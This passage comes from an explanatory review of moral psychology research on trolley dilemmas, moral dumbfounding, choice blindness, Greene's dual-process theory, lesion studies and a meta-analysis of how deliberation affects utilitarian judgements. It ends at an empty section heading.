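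Rates of dumbfounded answers for the other stories ranged from 9% to 38%. The lowest was in the mixed group, for a story about a man who breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week. The highest was in a separate Chinese sample of 123 people, for a story about a laboratory assistant who eats flesh from a corpse due to be thrown away. Between 39% and 50% of the people who read several stories gave the dumbfounded answer at least once. The participants were all students or graduates, or people recruited through a university, so we cannot treat these figures as national rates. They do show that dumbfounding is not limited to Western students.

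In a version of Footbridge, 26% of the Indian sample and 19% of the mixed sample said that it was wrong to push a man off the bridge to save five others, but that they could not think of a reason. These participants can hardly have overlooked the obvious reason, which is that pushing him kills him. More likely, they thought that it did not answer the case for saving five people, which they had just read. If so, at least some "dumbfounded" answers mean "I can't think of a reason that would win this argument," which many people with good reasons could say.

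### Occupying people's attention

Several experiments have tested Haidt's prediction about people who make judgements while distracted by a second task, which psychologists call cognitive load. In an early set of four experiments by McHugh and co-workers, load made people less likely to give reasons in two experiments but not in the other two.

The results were clearer in *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023), a preregistered study with 1,686 participants. As Haidt predicted, people under cognitive load were less likely to give reasons and more likely to be dumbfounded, but the load did not lead them to change their judgements. This suggests that finding reasons takes effort, and that people can go on condemning an act without making that effort.

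The study is weaker evidence against the idea that reasons matter than it first appears. The extra people who were dumbfounded under load would presumably have given a reason if nothing had distracted them. They might have invented it on the spot, as Haidt would expect, but they may instead have had it all along and failed to recall it. A person who worked out years ago why incest is wrong could give the same verdict under load and still struggle to explain it.

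### Principles that people use but cannot state

Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) say in *Our multi-system moral psychology* that people's inability to explain many of their strong moral convictions was a central motive for treating moral judgement as intuition. But people might be following a moral principle that they can't state, just as most native English speakers can't state the rule that makes them say "a big red ball" rather than "a red big ball". To test this, researchers need to identify the principle a person is using and then ask whether the person can state it.

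Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) did this with pairs of stories that differed in one respect. In some pairs, a character caused a death by acting in one story and by failing to act in the other. In others, the death was a means of saving people in one story and a foreseen side effect in the other. In the rest, the character touched the victim in only one of the stories. Of these differences, the last two could explain why more people accept the sacrifice in Switch than in Footbridge. If someone judged the two stories in a pair differently, the researchers asked for a justification.

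People judged the harm as worse when it came from an action rather than a failure to act, when it was a means rather than a side effect, and when it involved physical contact. In explaining their judgements, they could generally cite the difference between acting and failing to act, and often physical contact. Most could not explain why it mattered whether the death was a means or a side effect, although their judgements depended on it.

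The Julie and Mark interview shows only that a student has stopped giving reasons. When researchers instead change one feature of a story and the judgement changes with it, they have evidence that the feature affected the judgement, whatever the person says about it. The unstated principle here is a respectable one, and philosophers have defended versions of it for centuries. Thomson needed long and careful arguments to explain the difference between Switch and Footbridge, so it would be unreasonable to expect an internet volunteer to do the same in a written comment.

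People who give no reason for a moral judgement may do so for different reasons. One may have a reason but be too polite to keep repeating it to an interviewer. Another may be using a principle she has never put into words. A third may have thought the matter through long ago, like Pizarro and Bloom's vegetarian, who still feels revulsion at the butcher's window. Others may have no reason at all. All of them might say "I just know it's wrong", so researchers can't tell them apart by that sentence alone.

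Finding the feature that drives a judgement does not show that it is a good reason for the judgement. Wheatley and Haidt's hypnotised participants judged more harshly when a story contained the word "often", which obviously did not justify the harsher judgement, and they could not have said why they did so. Physical contact is a harder case. People judge a killing more severely when the killer touches the victim, yet some who notice this about themselves doubt that touch should matter. Once people can state the principle they have been using, they can at least ask whether they want to keep it.

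### Defending the opposite view

People can also give fluent reasons that have nothing to do with how they reached a view. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) showed this in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, using a survey that changed after people had filled it in. They gave 160 people in Sweden a clipboard with statements about moral principles and current issues, and asked them to mark how far they agreed with each. One statement was about whether governments should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

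The clipboard had a patch of glue on the back. When participants folded the first page over, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the glue and came off, exposing the same statements with their meaning reversed. The participants' marks stayed in place, so a person who had agreed that governments should forbid such monitoring now appeared to have agreed that governments should permit it. The researchers then asked participants to read out some of the statements and explain their answers.

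Two of the statements that each participant discussed had been reversed, and 69% of participants missed at least one of the reversals. This failure to notice that an answer is not the one you chose is called choice blindness. Just over half of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view on at least one reversed statement. This is clear evidence of post hoc rationalisation, because the reasons people gave for the reversed view could not have caused their original answer.

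The experiment is weaker evidence of how participants had arrived at their original answers. Some may have noticed something odd and gone along with it to avoid looking foolish, much as Royzman's students dropped reasons to please an interviewer. Others may have had no firm opinion. A thoughtful person can see considerable merit on both sides of a question like surveillance, and may have sincerely accepted the arguments they gave for the side they hadn't originally chosen. People would probably be much quicker to notice an altered answer that approved of what Julie and Mark did.

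The results also fit poorly with the simplest version of Haidt's view, in which a person's intuition stays fixed and their reasons serve to defend it. The students in Virginia kept their verdict after they ran out of reasons, but many of the Swedish participants defended whichever view they believed was theirs, even after the experimenters had swapped it. A sincere and articulate defence of a moral opinion therefore shows what can be said for it, but not necessarily why the person holds it.

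## The theory that emotion and cost-benefit reasoning compete

Many people who would throw the switch refuse to push the man, though either act kills one person to save five. Haidt's model can describe these as two different intuitions but does not explain why they differ. Joshua Greene's dual-process theory offers an explanation, in which an automatic emotional response and a controlled weighing of costs and benefits both contribute to moral judgement and favour opposite answers in Footbridge.

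Greene also gives deliberation a larger role than Haidt does. According to Greene, anyone who approves of pushing the man has reasoned their way past a strong intuition, which Haidt thinks people seldom do.

### Why Switch and Footbridge feel different

In both cases, cost-benefit reasoning favors acting, because it saves a net four lives. In Switch, little counts against acting, and most people approve. In Footbridge, the thought of shoving someone to his death also sets off an emotional alarm, and people feel, without counting lives, that the act is wrong. To approve of the push, they have to keep the cost-benefit result in mind and follow it despite the alarm. Greene expects this to take effort, so many people go with the alarm instead, though about half of the website visitors in Awad's study endorsed the sacrifice in Footbridge. Greene originally held that the alarm was also faster than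 cost-benefit reasoning, but he has since given up that claim.

What sets off the alarm is less clear. Greene proposed, only as a first attempt, that it responds to harm that is "up close and personal". A philosopher might instead answer that pushing the man uses him as a means, whereas the workman in Switch just happens to be in the way. Greene (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, describes a difficulty for this answer. If the side track loops back towards the five, so that only the workman's body will stop the trolley from reaching them, throwing the switch uses him as a means too, yet most people still approve.

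The paired stories of Cushman, Young and Hauser suggest that physical contact and using someone as a means both help set off the alarm. *Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) argues from this that the alarm cannot be pure feeling, because the mind must work out what kind of act it is before the feeling can start.

### What the brain scans found

Greene and his colleagues scanned nine people in each of two experiments while they answered 60 short problems. Some, such as whether to take a bus or a train, had nothing to do with morality. The "impersonal" moral problems included Switch and keeping the money from a lost wallet. The "personal" ones included Footbridge, stealing one person's organs to give to five others, and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat.

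In both experiments, the personal problems produced more activity in areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion. Some areas linked to working memory were less active, although one of these differences did not appear in the second experiment. People in the second experiment also took longer to call a personal violation "appropriate" than to call it "inappropriate", as expected if they had to overcome an emotional response.

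*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) reports that a reanalysis by McGuire and colleagues traced the timing result to a small set of problems in which fewer than 5% of people approved of the act. Without those problems, the pattern disappeared. The scans compared kinds of story rather than kinds of answer. They suggest that people respond differently to a story about a lifeboat than to one about a wallet, but they do not show that two processes conflict over Footbridge.

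Greene's group came closer to that in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), which focused on difficult personal dilemmas, such as whether to kill a crying baby to save a group of townspeople. These dilemmas produced more activity than easy ones in the anterior cingulate cortex, which the researchers took as a sign of conflict. When people approved of the killing, there was more activity in part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in abstract reasoning and self-control, but also in an area linked to emotion. The researchers accepted that this counted against the simplest version of their view, in which reasoning is wholly on one side and emotion wholly on the other.

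A more general problem with inferring mental processes from brain scans is that when a region does many jobs, its activity doesn't show which one it is doing. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, for example, is involved in working memory and all kinds of decisions. Researchers now place the supposedly emotional areas in the default mode network, which is active when people's minds wander, and Quinlan and Cohen cite a study linking that network to how much detail people are holding in mind. Stories about lifeboats may activate these areas simply because they are more vivid. The imaging results fit Greene's theory, but they fit several others about as well.

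### Patients with damage to different regions

Brain damage provides better evidence about causes, because researchers can see how judgements differ when a region no longer works. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six people with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region needed for normal emotion. Their intelligence was generally intact, but they showed much less empathy, embarrassment and guilt than most people. The researchers compared them with 12 healthy volunteers and 12 patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain.

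Studies of people with blunted emotions could have counted against Greene's theory. If emotion only follows a moral judgement, these people should judge normally in every kind of case. If emotion helps cause the judgement, as Greene claims, they should give unusual answers to personal dilemmas and ordinary answers to other ones.

The patients answered the 18 non-moral and 11 impersonal scenarios much as the other groups did. In the 21 personal scenarios, their odds of approving were 2.8 times those of the healthy volunteers and 3.3 times those of the other patients. The difference came entirely from 13 scenarios in which there was a serious argument for the harm, such as smothering one's baby to save a number of people. In those, their odds of approving were 4.7 and 5.4 times as high, respectively. All six patients still rejected the harm in the other eight scenarios, which included abandoning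 a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it.

In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (2016), McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues found the opposite change after damage to the hippocampus, a region people need for remembering events and imagining scenes. They gave the same scenarios, with changes such as pounds for dollars, to five men with hippocampal damage and 11 healthy men. In the 13 high-conflict scenarios, the patients approved of the harm 33.8% of the time, compared with 65.0% for the healthy men. The groups did not differ on the other scenarios.

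Afterwards, most of the healthy men said they had pictured these scenes vividly and thought about the later benefits of saving lives. Most of the patients said they had not pictured the scenes in particular detail and had gone by what felt right or wrong. McCormick and colleagues conclude that someone who can't imagine the consequences is left with the emotional response. The patients did have higher skin conductance, a measure of arousal based on sweating, than the healthy men. But it was higher for every kind of scenario, including one about harvesting turnips, so it does not seem to be a specific reaction to killing.

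The approval rates of the two patient groups are not directly comparable, although McCormick and colleagues set them side by side, at 70.5% after ventromedial damage and 33.8% after hippocampal damage. The healthy men in the British study approved almost as often as Koenigs's patients. The healthy volunteers in Koenigs's study approved only about a third of the time, an estimate calculated from the odds ratio, which is close to the rate for the British patients. The samples must have differed in ways unrelated to brain damage. The comparisons within each study are sounder, though they depend on six patients in one study and five in the other.

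Ventromedial damage may also affect more than emotional responses. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of patient studies, reports that patients with this damage pay little attention to intentions and judge attempted or accidental harm mainly by the outcome. They might therefore approve of the push because they focus on its outcome, whatever they feel about pushing.

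Moll and de Oliveira-Souza raised another objection to Greene's reading. The damage seemed to extend to a part of the prefrontal cortex that he had credited with supporting utilitarian responses, so the patients should have given fewer of them. Greene replied that patients who feel no alarm have no emotional response to suppress, and can weigh costs and benefits with regions that are still intact. This reply is coherent, but it would be more convincing if he had predicted the result.

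### Values stored for actions and values worked out from outcomes

Cushman thinks emotion versus reason is the wrong way to distinguish the two processes. The cost-benefit process needs feeling, because knowing that five is more than one will not move anyone to act unless they also care about the five. The emotional alarm needs information, because it responds differently to pushing someone and flipping a switch. He proposes instead that one process attaches value directly to actions, such as hitting, and the other to outcomes, such as a broken nose.

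He takes this from research on reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from reward and punishment. A "model-free" learner stores a value for each action based on its past results, but keeps no record of why those results occurred. A "model-based" learner uses a model of what causes what to work out which action will lead to the best result.

An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to the trolley problem. Suppose a boy pushes a classmate and gets a scolding worth −8 to him. His stored value for pushing starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the value of each new result, so it falls to −4 after the first scolding and −6 after a second. Years later he may have forgotten both scoldings, but his stored value for pushing is still −6.

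Now he considers Footbridge. If he counts each death as −1, pushing the man leads to an outcome 4 points better than doing nothing. Adding the stored value gives 4 − 6 = −2, so he refuses. Nobody ever scolded him for throwing a railway switch, so that action has a stored value of 0, and in Switch he gets +4 and approves. With 20 people on the track, even the push comes out at 19 − 6 = +13. (Real people may not combine the two values by simple addition.)

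Cushman and his co-workers found some direct evidence of stored action values when they had people perform harmless acts that looked violent, such as shooting someone with a fake gun or hitting a plastic baby doll against a table. Blood vessels in the participants' extremities narrowed, a bodily sign of aversion, more than when they watched the same acts or made similar movements that did not look harmful. Participants presumably would have refused if they had expected to injure anyone.

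In later studies, people rated how upset they would feel in various situations. Those who disliked the thought of stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife were more likely to reject sacrifices in moral dilemmas, even when they did the two tasks two years apart. Distress at seeing a footballer break his leg, which is a bad outcome without a harmful action, predicted answers to the dilemmas weakly or not at all.

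Cushman's version also covers cases outside the trolley literature. People usually think it worse to poison someone than to withhold the antidote, even though the victim dies either way. Only the poisoning involves an action with a stored value. Likewise, incest may still repel someone who accepts that Julie and Mark came to no harm.

Stored aversion cannot fully explain moral condemnation, though. Most people dislike unblocking a drain but don't think it is wrong. If the aversion comes from past rewards and punishments, people with different histories should reach different moral judgements, but there is little evidence on whether they do.

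### Estimating the two influences separately

A researcher can't tell from a single "yes" to pushing the man how strongly either process affected the answer. In 2013, Conway and Gawronski addressed this with process dissociation, which uses one set of answers to estimate concern for consequences and rejection of harm separately. The method requires two kinds of dilemma. In an incongruent dilemma, such as Footbridge, the harm does more good than bad, so the two considerations conflict. In a congruent dilemma, such as killing one person to spare others mild discomfort, the harm does more bad than good, so both considerations count against it.

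Let U be the probability that concern for consequences settles the answer. Let D be the probability that rejection of harm settles it when concern for consequences has not. If neither settles it, the model assumes that the person accepts the harm. The probabilities of rejecting the harm are then:

P(reject, congruent) = U + (1 − U)D

P(reject, incongruent) = (1 − U)D

Suppose someone rejects the harm in 80% of congruent dilemmas and 50% of incongruent ones. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U = 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. The second equation then gives D = 0.50 / 0.70, or about 0.71. In incongruent dilemmas, this person decides by consequences 30% of the time, by rejection of harm 50% of the time (0.70 × 0.71), and by neither the remaining 20%.

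A second person might reject the harm half the time in both kinds of dilemma, which gives a U of 0 and a D of 0.50. On Footbridge-style dilemmas alone, the two people look identical, since each gives a utilitarian response half the time. But the second person approves of the killing just as often when it achieves almost nothing, and shows no sign of caring how many people it saves.

In the dilemmas used for process dissociation, rejecting the harm always means doing nothing, so a person who just dislikes interfering will get a high D. Gawronski and others therefore developed the CNI model in 2017, which estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N), and a general preference for inaction (I). It adds dilemmas in which the norm requires action, such as stopping another person from doing harm.

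| Dilemma | Answer if consequences decide | Answer if the norm decides | Answer from a preference for inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting; acting does more good than harm | Act | Don't act | Don't act |
| Norm forbids acting; acting does more harm than good | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |
| Norm requires acting; acting does more good than harm | Act | Act | Don't act |
| Norm requires acting; acting does more harm than good | Don't act | Act | Don't act |

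Each column has a different pattern, so the model can separate the three influences. Under the usual scoring, people with more psychopathic traits give more utilitarian responses. But Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, report that in studies using the CNI model, these people tend to be less sensitive to both consequences and norms. Greater concern for the people saved therefore doesn't explain why they approve of more sacrifices.

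### Allowing for people who feel torn

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer think the CNI model still has two flaws. It assumes that consequences influence people's judgments equally in all four kinds of dilemma, although the benefit may be five lives in one and relief from mild discomfort in another. It also cannot represent someone who feels torn between consequences and norms, because it lets norms affect the answer only if consequences do not.

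Their Conflict model drops the first assumption and lets people skip a dilemma. When the considerations disagree, a person may notice the conflict and then either resolve it or skip. The chance of resolving it in favour of consequences is C / (C + N). With C at 0.30 and N at 0.50, that is 0.30 / 0.80, or 37.5%.

In a test of this, 787 people each judged 12 scenarios in two sessions a week apart. If the CNI model were right, they would have skipped equally often whether or not norms and consequences conflicted. They didn't, and the Conflict model matched the pattern of answers better. The experiment probably underestimates how often people are undecided, because participants were asked not to skip more than twice.

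### Do utilitarian answers show concern for everyone?

Classical utilitarians must be willing to sacrifice one person to save five, but they must also give everyone's welfare equal weight, including that of strangers abroad, and on some views give away most of their income. In *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) object that researchers have treated answers to trolley problems as evidence of this wider outlook without checking whether the people who give those answers hold it.

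When researchers checked whether people who accept more sacrifices also show more impartial concern for others, they found no connection or a negative one. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018), by the same group, reports that these people were no more inclined to give money to people in need in poor countries, reject favouritism towards their compatriots or identify with the whole of humanity. Kahane adds in *Sidetracked by trolleys* that ordinary people approve of a sacrifice more often if they benefit themselves. Their answers also depend on whether the victims are foreigners or compatriots, and strangers or relatives. Egoists also reject many conventional moral rules, but for quite different reasons than utilitarians do.

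Conway, Greene and two colleagues replied in 2018 that sacrificial judgements do reflect concern for the greater good, drawing on process dissociation and on the judgements of philosophers. The worked example shows why process dissociation helps their case. If many people in a sample approve regardless of the numbers, their answers will hide any link between a real concern for consequences and behaviour such as giving to charity. Greene's theory also requires only that the number of lives saved makes people more inclined to approve, not that anyone is a thoroughgoing utilitarian. Someone can want to save five strangers on a track without wanting to give away half their salary.

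The 2026 data partly support both sides. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer had participants judge an argument between two fictitious people, one defending utilitarian answers and the other deontological ones, and sorted participants by whom they supported. The roughly 22% who consistently took the utilitarian side were somewhat more likely than the deontological group to condemn selfish choices, such as buying luxuries instead of saving distant strangers. But a separate group, about 14% of the sample, condemned those choices more strongly and had no clear preference between the two theories. In a trolley case where participants could sacrifice either themselves or a stranger, this group tended to sacrifice themselves, while the utilitarian group tended to sacrifice the stranger. Kahane is therefore right that the usual dilemmas miss a large part of utilitarian ethics, but people who accept the sacrifice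 aren't necessarily indifferent to the lives it saves.

### Does the scoring assume the theory?

Quinlan and Cohen's more basic complaint is that researchers can count "yes" as a product of utilitarian reasoning only if they assume that people use no kinds of reasoning beyond the theory's two, that each kind always favours the same answer, and that nobody makes mistakes in applying either. If half of a sample approves in Switch, half the people may have reasoned each way, or everyone may have answered at random. A study that relies on these assumptions to label its data can't use the data to confirm them.

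In their view, process dissociation and the CNI model have the same problem, because both assume that each process is free of error. The equations support this objection. Suppose someone has no aversion to harm and always tries to save the most lives, but makes a mistake one time in ten. This person rejects the harm in 90% of congruent dilemmas and 10% of incongruent ones. That gives U = 0.80 and D = 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50, which looks like a substantial aversion to harm but comes entirely from mistakes. The Conflict model answers part of the objection, because it allows a person who feels both considerations to go either way, but it still does not allow for plain mistakes.

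Quinlan and Cohen suggest replacing the labels with "Option A" and "Option B" to check which conclusions still follow. In an experiment by Bostyn and colleagues (2018), people believed that five mice would get an electric shock unless they pressed a button to send it to a single mouse. Only 16% left the button alone, compared with 34% of those who just read about the choice. The researchers described this as more consequentialist decision-making. With neutral labels, we know only that people pressed the button more often when the mice were in front of them. A greater readiness to act would explain that just as well as consequentialist reasoning.

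They prefer a theory that Cohen helped to develop, in which people use one process for all choices, comparing how much they value each option. When the values are close, people decide slowly and inconsistently. Under this theory, reluctance to push the man is a bias towards inaction rather than a second kind of moral thinking. They report that it explains over 90% of the variation in several experiments on choices and response times. They have an obvious stake in the comparison, but it is reasonable for them to ask Greene's supporters to name a result that would refute his theory.

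Koenigs's study partly meets that demand, because normal answers from patients with blunted emotions would have counted against the theory. Its main result also does not depend on the labels, since the patients chose Option A more often in precisely the dilemmas where Greene would expect it. This is good evidence that emotion affects the answer, but weaker evidence for two separate processes. A single process could also produce the result if damage to a brain region involved in emotion changed how much people value each option or how reluctant they are to act.

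## What changes when people are made to think longer

Greene's theory, as he first stated it, predicts that people who think longer about Footbridge will approve of the push more often, because approving takes effort. People who are hurried or distracted should approve less often. Haidt would expect extra time to change few answers, since most people will spend it defending the answer they already have. Researchers can test these predictions by varying how much ordinary volunteers can deliberate.

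### How experimenters add or remove deliberation

Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, describes four standard methods, each of which can go wrong.

In cognitive load experiments, participants typically have to remember a complicated pattern of dots on a four-by-four grid while following a story. A comparison group remembers a simpler pattern or none at all. People can still deliberate if the memory task is too easy, but they may lose track of the story or give up on the dots if it is too hard.

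A simpler method is to control when people answer. Some experimenters set a deadline, others make people wait before answering, and many compare the two. But a hurried reader may misunderstand the story, and someone who has to wait half a minute may spend it thinking about something else.

Experimenters can also tell people to think carefully, or to give the first answer that comes to mind. But participants given such instructions can easily guess what the experimenter expects. Someone told to think "carefully and logically" may choose the option that saves the most lives because that sounds like what a logical person would do. Paxton and colleagues tried to encourage reflection less directly, by giving people arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers before the dilemmas.

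The last method, depletion, is to tire people out before they make a judgement. One team kept 26 people awake for 53 hours, and another put volunteers through a hard session on an exercise bike. Exhaustion and stress affect both mood and concentration, so a change in either could explain a changed judgement. Milder versions use a demanding mental task, but some psychologists doubt that such a task reduces people's capacity for the next one.

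Careful experimenters include a manipulation check, a separate test of whether the method changed how people were thinking. The most common check is whether the deliberating group took longer to answer. This is weak evidence when the experimenter controls how long people take, because people who have to wait will answer later whether or not they use the time to think.

### An early result and a larger experiment

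Greene and his colleagues ran one of the first load experiments in 2008, with 82 students. Contrary to the theory's prediction, the load did not make people give fewer utilitarian responses, but it slowed those responses by about three quarters of a second. It did not slow deontological responses. Greene took this as support for the theory because the load had interfered only with utilitarian responses.

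Suter and Hertwig (2011) found that the answers themselves changed. They put 67 people under time pressure or made them wait, and told another 80 either to answer quickly or to deliberate carefully. People who were rushed or told to answer quickly gave more deontological responses in dilemmas like Footbridge, but not in dilemmas like Switch. Greene would expect this pattern, but the groups were so small that a few unusual participants could have produced much of it.

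In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues tested the same idea on a much larger scale. In their main experiment, 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States judged four dilemmas. About half had to answer each one within 35 seconds, and the rest had to wait 35 seconds before answering. In a second experiment, 311 Swedish students judged the dilemmas with or without a cognitive load.

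Two of the dilemmas were Switch and Footbridge. In Fumes, a hospital watchman can divert deadly fumes from a room with three patients to a room with one. In Lifeboat, the passengers of an overloaded boat can stay afloat by throwing an injured person overboard. The table gives the share of people who accepted the sacrifice.

| Dilemma | 35-second limit | 35-second wait | Load | No load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
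| Switch | 66% | 59% | 67% | 72% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% | 9% | 11% |
| Fumes | 59% | 55% | 69% | 80% |
| Lifeboat, injured person sure to die anyway | 46% | 51% | 73% | 70% |
| Lifeboat, injured person not sure to die | not asked | not asked | 23% | 18% |
| Average | 48.6% | 45.3% | 46.0% | 50.7% |

Neither average difference was statistically significant. People in a hurry accepted slightly more sacrifices than people who had to wait, but people under load accepted slightly fewer than people under no load. The main experiment was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17, so it would probably have detected a sizeable overall effect of time pressure.

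The clearest result goes against Greene. In Footbridge, 25% of the hurried group approved of the push, compared with 15% of those who waited. Some hurried people may have misread the story or clicked at random, which would pull the figure towards 50%. Random answering can't be the whole explanation, though, because in Switch the hurried group was further from 50% than the group that waited.

The two versions of Lifeboat also suggest that the facts matter more than the time to think about them. In the first version, the injured person will die whatever happens. Tinghög and colleagues removed this detail for a later group of students, and approval fell from about 70% to about 20%, with or without a load. The later group contained different students and had a heavier load task, but neither difference is at all likely to explain so wide a gap. Even distracted people evidently took in a fact that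 bears on whether the act is wrong. One of Haidt's signs of after-the-fact reasoning is a judgement that barely changes when the facts change a great deal, but these judgements changed a lot.

### Combining 68 studies

Tinghög's experiment is one of many, and it tested only particular versions of two methods. Rehren combined the results of 68 studies in which a total of 14,003 adults judged sacrificial dilemmas. He counted an effect as positive if more deliberation went with more utilitarian responses. He left out studies that asked what people would do, since someone might think it right to push the man and still be unable to do it.

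The average effect was g = 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12 and a p-value of 0.057. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this far from zero if there were no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The effect is small whether or not it counts as significant. If half of a group would approve of a sacrifice without extra deliberation, an effect of 0.06 means about 53% would approve with it. Even at the top of the confidence interval, only about 55% would.

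The true effect may be smaller still, because small studies that went against Greene's prediction seem to be missing from the published literature. One standard correction, which adds imaginary studies until the results look symmetrical, added 17 and lowered the estimate to −0.02. Another gave −0.11, which would mean that deliberation makes people slightly less utilitarian, but this method is known to overcorrect. The average effect is probably close to zero.

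Greene's supporters can reply that the methods may not have worked. In studies with a successful manipulation check, the average effect was 0.11 (interval 0.01 to 0.21), which is statistically significant and in the predicted direction. This is the best evidence for the theory in this set of studies, but the effect is small, was not corrected for missing results, and did not differ reliably from the average in the other studies. Rehren also points out that if the methods usually fail, the experiments that seemed to support Greene are uninformative too.

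Another reply is that many of the studies used the wrong dilemmas. Greene had said that researchers should test his theory on personal dilemmas like Footbridge, preferably ones that divide people. But the average effect was 0.03 in studies that used only personal dilemmas and 0.05 in those that used only the divisive kind, both indistinguishable from zero. The result also didn't depend on the crude yes-or-no scoring. In the twelve studies that used process dissociation, more deliberation raised the estimated concern for consequences by 0.11, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.23, which includes zero.

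Studies that used several methods at once, such as a deadline together with an instruction to answer fast, had an average effect of −0.09. This is the opposite of what Greene predicted, even though one might expect combined methods to produce the strongest results. Two research teams tested most of the people in this group, so the result may reflect something particular to their stories. The average was higher among students and in European samples (0.15 for both), which no version of the theory had predicted. With so many ways of dividing up the data, a few differences like these will appear by chance.

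The experiments also gave people only more time or attention, usually for seconds or minutes, to consider a story they had already read, with no new facts or arguments. Someone deciding whether to put a parent into a care home thinks for much longer and learns more while deciding. An average effect near zero in these studies is therefore good evidence about a short pause for thought, but much weaker evidence about weeks of thought.

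### Why an average can hide changes

Even within these experiments, people may have changed their minds when the average effect was near zero. Suppose 100 people judge Footbridge quickly and 40 approve of the push. With more time, 12 of those 40 decide against it, and 12 of the other 60 decide in favour. Twenty-four people have changed their answers, but the number who approve is still 40, so an experimenter who compared a hurried group with an unhurried one would report no effect.

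*The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) reports an experiment in which native English speakers fluent in Spanish answered 24 dilemmas in one of the two languages, first immediately and then again with as much time as they liked. Those who used Spanish took longer to reach a first answer, felt less sure of it and reversed it more often. But their decisions were no more utilitarian than those of people who used English, so the extra reversals seem to have largely cancelled out.

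Changes can also cancel out across dilemmas. In Rehren's data, 81% of the variation in results came from differences within the same study, and only about 2% came from differences between studies. Deliberation may therefore make people more utilitarian about one dilemma and less so about another. Similarly, hurrying people raised approval of the push in Tinghög's experiment but may have lowered approval of throwing someone off the lifeboat.

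Sometimes the changes do not cancel out, and the average moves away from the utilitarian answer, the opposite of what Greene predicted. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022) had 119 Japanese women at university judge the standard trolley case. When they answered quickly, 52.9% gave the utilitarian response. That fell to 43.7% after they deliberated and 37.0% after a group discussion. Haidt's model gives other people more influence than private thought, but the women's answers had already shifted by a similar amount before the discussion began. The study was small and covered one dilemma in one group, so it is weak evidence about people in general.

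### Asking the same person twice

Researchers need two answers from the same person to find changes that an average would hide. In a two-response design, people first give the answer that comes to mind while working under a tight deadline and holding a complex visual pattern in memory. They then see the dilemma again and give a final answer, with no deadline or pattern to remember.

Bago and De Neys (2018) used this design in *The intuitive greater good* to test whether people reach utilitarian judgments by correcting their first response. If they do, most people who end up approving of a sacrifice should have rejected it at first. For example, of 50 people who end up approving, perhaps 40 would have said "no" at first. If 45 had instead said "yes" from the start, deliberation could not have produced most of the utilitarian responses.

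*Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (De Neys, 2020) reports that across several studies, the vast majority of people whose final answer was utilitarian had already given that answer under pressure. They did not need to overcome a contrary first reaction.

There are two reasons for caution. A person who has just said it is right to push the man may repeat it only to look consistent, as people did in some of the dumbfounding interviews. And neither a deadline nor remembering a dot pattern can guarantee that all deliberation stops. Seeing that five is more than one takes very little effort, so a person might manage it while remembering the dots.

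Most of the studies in Rehren's meta-analysis compared separate groups of people who each answered only once, so the worry about consistency does not apply to them. Those studies could have missed changes that cancelled out, but the two-response design would have caught them. Both kinds of study find little sign of people correcting themselves towards the utilitarian response, so this probably does not happen often in short experiments.

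People who keep the same view after thinking longer may still change how strongly they hold it. Vega and colleagues found that few people switched sides after rethinking, but many moved along the scale within the same side. Someone might go from thinking the push is clearly wrong to thinking it is probably wrong, a change that an experimenter who recorded only yes or no would miss. This could matter a good deal outside the laboratory, where a less certain person may be more willing to listen to someone who disagrees.

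### Why people reconsider some answers and leave others alone

A moral judgement usually comes with a sense of how right it is, and this sense seems to influence whether people think further. In *Metacognition in moral decisions*, Vega, Mata and colleagues (2021) asked people to answer dilemmas quickly and rate how right each answer felt, then gave them time to rethink. The less right an answer had felt, the longer people spent rethinking it and the more likely they were to change it.

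People who thought the sacrifice completely wrong or completely right answered faster, and felt more strongly that their answer was right, than people who took a moderate view. Whether the answer was utilitarian or deontological did not consistently predict how right it felt. Someone who is sure that the man should be pushed may therefore be as hard to persuade as someone who is sure of the opposite.

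In both of their preregistered studies, including one with a different set of dilemmas, Hu and colleagues also found that the less right people said an answer felt, the longer they rethought it and the more often they reversed it. They suggest that an answer feels right partly because it came easily, whatever its content. Their first study fits this, since working in a foreign language slowed people down and made them less sure. But the feeling may only reflect how evenly balanced the considerations seemed, and that balance would then explain both the doubt and the change of mind.

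On either explanation, people tend to spend their extra time on judgements they already doubt. That is reasonable if confidence is a good guide to being right. But people with a strong, mistaken intuition feel little need to reconsider it, even though they have the most reason to. If you felt certain at lunch that your friend's flatmate had behaved badly, you would probably have spent much less time reconsidering his side on the walk home than if you had felt some doubt.

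### Judgements that change without new reasons

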